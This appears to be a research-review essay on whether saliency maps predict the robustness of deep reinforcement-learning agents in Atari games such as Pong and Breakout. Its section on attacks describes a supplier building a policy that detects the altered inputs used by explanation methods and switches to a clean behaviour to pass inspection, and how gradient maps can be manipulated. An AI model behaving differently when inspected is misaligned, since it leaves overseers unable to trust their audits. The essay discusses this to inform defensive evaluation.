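The claim that low saliency means safety is correct in one case. Song and colleagues point out that if no possible change to the level-specific features alters the policy's output in any state, the return is the same in every level and the generalisation gap is zero. A saliency profile cannot establish that condition, because it gives an average over a sample of frames, usually for one kind of perturbation.

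Averages can hide a feature that is rarely important but critical when it is. Suppose a warning light appears in one driving frame out of 200 and gets all the saliency in that frame. Its average share is 0.5%, which would put it at the bottom of the profile, even though the car may crash if the policy doesn't recognise the light. Redundant cues can also score low, as the arrow and the light did in the driving game.

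The same low saliency score can also support opposite conclusions. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. Saliency on the ball was very low as it approached the agent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against one predictable opponent, and was therefore not robust. But the low saliency could also mean that the policy would cope well with changes to the ball. A few games against a different opponent would help to decide between these readings.

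### The Pong shortcut

As described earlier, agents in Pong can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* had already suggested this in 2021. The study compared two opponents in a custom version of the game, one that followed the ball only when it was approaching and one that always followed it. Agents trained against the second opponent seemed to learn better policies and often won with 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. But the paper describes them as unsuitable for playing against people, because they seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. In this case, the training setup that led to higher scores probably also made the policies less reliable.

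Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut in agents whose decisions they could read directly. These agents, called SCoBots, convert the frame into a list of objects, compute relations such as distances and speeds, and choose an action with a decision tree. In one Pong state, the tree based the move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more dependable cue.

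To test the finding on ordinary agents, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. PPO agents fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents had similar losses. Yet the original saliency maps for both algorithms had highlighted the ball and both paddles. When Delfosse and colleagues retrained SCoBots without information about the opponent, the agents could play with the opponent's paddle visible or invisible, so the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to play well.

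Delfosse and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on whether the maps are faithful to the policies, but that may be too harsh. The maps marked the opponent's paddle as important, and hiding it showed that the policies did rely on it. The maps couldn't show what the policies used it for. The high saliency on the ball was more misleading, since the agents couldn't play from the ball alone. Hiding the paddle also makes every frame unfamiliar, which may explain some of the drop in performance. The test by Blüml and colleagues, which keeps the paddle visible but still, better separates reliance on the paddle from reliance on the ball.

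The shortcut depends on training against one fixed opponent, so varying the opponent is an obvious remedy. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that DQN agents learned more robust skills when the opponent's behaviour changed during training. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and modifiable set of Atari games, makes tests easier to run. The ten changes to Pong it lists include an opponent that moves at random, which would make the opponent's paddle a poor guide to the ball, and a score display that always shows zero.

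### Two balls and moving buttons

Saliency predicted behaviour better in the two-ball version of Pong, where agents mostly went for the more salient ball. The profiles of the two groups were also almost completely separate, with an ANOSIM R of 0.97 for 50 agents per version.

The most useful result for reliability is that agents that earned nothing for hitting the second ball still had some saliency on it and still went for it in some of the trials. The saliency profile therefore revealed a wasteful habit that an investigator might not notice from the score. But Beylier and colleagues compared only group averages. They don't report whether, among agents with the same reward, those with more saliency on the second ball chased it more often. That would be a harder test, because a difference in rewards could not explain a positive result.

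The colour control also doesn't show how agents trained with one set of colours would respond to the other, which it would need to do to establish robustness. The main text says that swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences, but the appendix describes new agents trained with the colours exchanged from the start, and reports their saliency instead of their choices.

In the moving-button experiment, the agents with more saliency on the buttons scored far lower, but they also played a harder version of the task, in which the buttons moved. The scores therefore don't show that relying on the buttons makes an agent worse.

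The paper's text mentions three agents per task, but its figures for this comparison give ten per group. The reported statistics show that ten is correct, because an unpaired t-test with ten agents per group and the reported effect size of 1.31 standard deviations gives the reported p-value of 0.009. With three per group, p would be about 0.18. Beylier and colleagues call the test paired, but a paired test with this effect size would give a smaller p-value of about 0.003. They repeated the measurement with gradient saliency and again found more saliency on the moving buttons, but describe that result as inconclusive.

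Ms. Pac-Man gives a simpler reason not to judge a policy's safety by whether its saliency profile seems sensible. Greydanus and colleagues examined weak agents that had little saliency on the ghosts and failed to avoid them, which led them to notice that the agents lost no reward when a ghost caught them. Low saliency on a hazard is therefore a reason to investigate, but high saliency doesn't guarantee a correct response, since an agent studied by Guo and colleagues ran into a salient ghost.

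### Whether some algorithms are more reliable overall

The recolouring test showed a sharp difference between algorithms, but Blüml and colleagues found a much more general weakness. They tested agents trained with DQN, two of its relatives (C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. In one variation of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, all the cars stand still. In a variation of Space Invaders, the shields move by one or three pixels, a change people often don't notice. Each agent played 30 episodes of each game.

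Every type of agent lost a significant part of its performance on the game variations overall, with SCoBots losing the least, at 20%. Blüml and colleagues concluded that changing the network's architecture, or the way the agent reaches its decisions, affected adaptation more than changing the learning algorithm did. IMPALA agents still scored above human experts on average in the variations, but they had a more complex network than the others, so the algorithm may not be the reason.

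Blüml and colleagues also had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and one variation. They report that people adapted far better than the agents, which is further evidence that the altered games weren't simply harder.

These results are compatible with the Breakout findings. A difference in brick saliency may predict what happens when the bricks change, but overall reliability depends on how an agent responds to many changes, most of which don't involve the bricks. DQN and PPO agents could have very different saliency profiles and still lose about the same amount of performance on average if each fails on different variations. Blüml and colleagues didn't compute saliency profiles for their agents, so their data can't show whether this happened.

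A direct test would measure the share of each agent's saliency on an object and the return it loses when that object changes, then compare agents trained by the same algorithm. Suppose ten DQN agents all have about 60% of their saliency on the bricks and lose 95% of their score after a recolouring, while ten PPO agents have 20% and lose nothing. The correlation between saliency and loss across all 20 agents would be close to 1, even if saliency had no relation to robustness within either group. Some other difference between the two algorithms could have caused the gap in robustness. The replay-memory experiment comes closest to this test, since brick saliency and robustness changed together among DQN agents, but it had only three agents for each memory size.

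### Attacks that use or mislead explanations

The expected loss assumes that changes occur by chance. An attacker would choose the change that does the most damage, so a weakness that hardly matters in ordinary use could become the most important one. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that use explanations for this purpose. One uses saliency to decide which features to perturb in cooperating agents' observations. Another uses explanations to find the critical time steps in an episode.

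Such attacks could also provide evidence that saliency predicts fragility. If perturbing the most salient features does more harm than perturbing randomly chosen features by the same amount, the maps indicate where the policy is weak. The random comparison is essential because a large enough perturbation will damage most policies, whichever features it changes.

A dishonest supplier could also build a policy that hides what it relies on. LIME, SHAP and similar methods run the agent on altered inputs, and many of these look unlike anything in normal use. The supplier could add a detector that recognises them and switches between two policies:

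$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{hidden}}(s) & \text{if the detector classifies } s \text{ as real,} \\ \pi_{\text{clean}}(s) & \text{if it classifies } s \text{ as altered.} \end{cases}$$

For example, a driving policy might normally follow a timer but switch to following the road whenever part of the image is grey. LIME alters nearly all the inputs it uses, so its map would describe the road-following behaviour and show high saliency on the road. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a policy that detects grey regions, so this is mainly a concern when someone wants an agent to pass an inspection.

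Realistic replacements make the disguise harder because they give the detector fewer signs that the image was altered. Changing the state of the environment is better still. If the investigator changes the timer inside the game and lets the game draw the frame, the policy receives an ordinary image, and its actions should show that it follows the timer.

Gradient maps have a different weakness, since a tiny change to the input can transform the map without changing the action. Consider a policy with one input and the output

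$$a(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(10{,}000\,x).$$

The second term, $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x)$, never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the gradient is $1 + 100\cos(10{,}000\,x)$, which can go from 101 to −99 when $x$ changes by about 0.0003. An attacker who can alter the observation by that much could reverse the sign of the saliency score while the agent behaves almost as before. A score based on masking a whole object is harder to manipulate because it compares the outputs for two very different inputs, and it can change only as much as those outputs do.

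### What people conclude from saliency maps

Saliency maps can also affect reliability by influencing people's decisions about whether to use an agent. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 university students videos of two of the hint-pixel agents, one overfit and one control, playing Breakout. The students watched the videos first without saliency maps and then with them, and judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

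| Answer | Without saliency | With saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The overfit agent | 48.4% (15 people) | 25.8% (8 people) |
| The control agent | 35.5% (11 people) | 58.1% (18 people) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 people) | 16.1% (5 people) |

The maps seem to have helped, although 13 of the 31 students still didn't choose the control agent. The percentages don't show how many students changed their answers. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, chance would produce a result this one-sided only 1.6% of the time. If 11 switched to it and four switched away, that probability would be 12%. Every student also saw the maps second, so some may have changed their answers just because they had watched the agents twice.

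Without saliency maps, 67.7% of the students thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball. With the maps, the same percentage correctly chose the hint pixels. In their comments, students generally said they had switched after noticing that the agent depended on "the green dots". But hint pixels have no purpose in Breakout, so anyone who notices saliency on them has reason to be suspicious. The Pong maps highlight only objects that belong in the game, so the survey doesn't show that people would detect the Pong shortcut. Saliency maps might even make people more confident in the Pong agents.

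*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) looked more closely at whether explanations produce justified trust by asking people to judge whether an update had improved an agent's policy. One group watched demonstrations chosen to contrast the policies, and they judged more accurately than two comparison groups. Their trust also matched the agent's performance more closely. The study used demonstrations instead of saliency maps, so it doesn't show that maps would have the same benefit. It also warns that people's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't always reflect its quality.

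High ratings from people alone are weak evidence that a policy is reliable. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated explanations based on causal models higher on average for being reliable (4.75) than for being predictable (4.00). These are opinions about the explanations, and the agents could still fail in a new environment. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch clips of an agent following either its original policy or an interpretable substitute, then rate their trust on a five-point scale. These ratings can measure calibration only if the researchers also compare them with how often each agent fails.

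Greater trust isn't always the right goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised study of 70 people to test the hypotheses that explanations would help them recognise why an agent failed and would increase their trust in it. These outcomes can conflict, because a person who correctly learns why an agent failed may have good reason to trust it less.

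Asking people to predict what an agent will do avoids this difficulty, because their predictions can be right or wrong. *xSRL* (2024) recruited 270 participants for three studies of agents with safety patches and asked them, among other things, which action an agent would take and whether it would reach its goal safely. A similar study of saliency could show people the profiles of a DQN agent and a PPO agent, ask which will lose more of its score when a particular object changes, and then run the altered game to check their answers.
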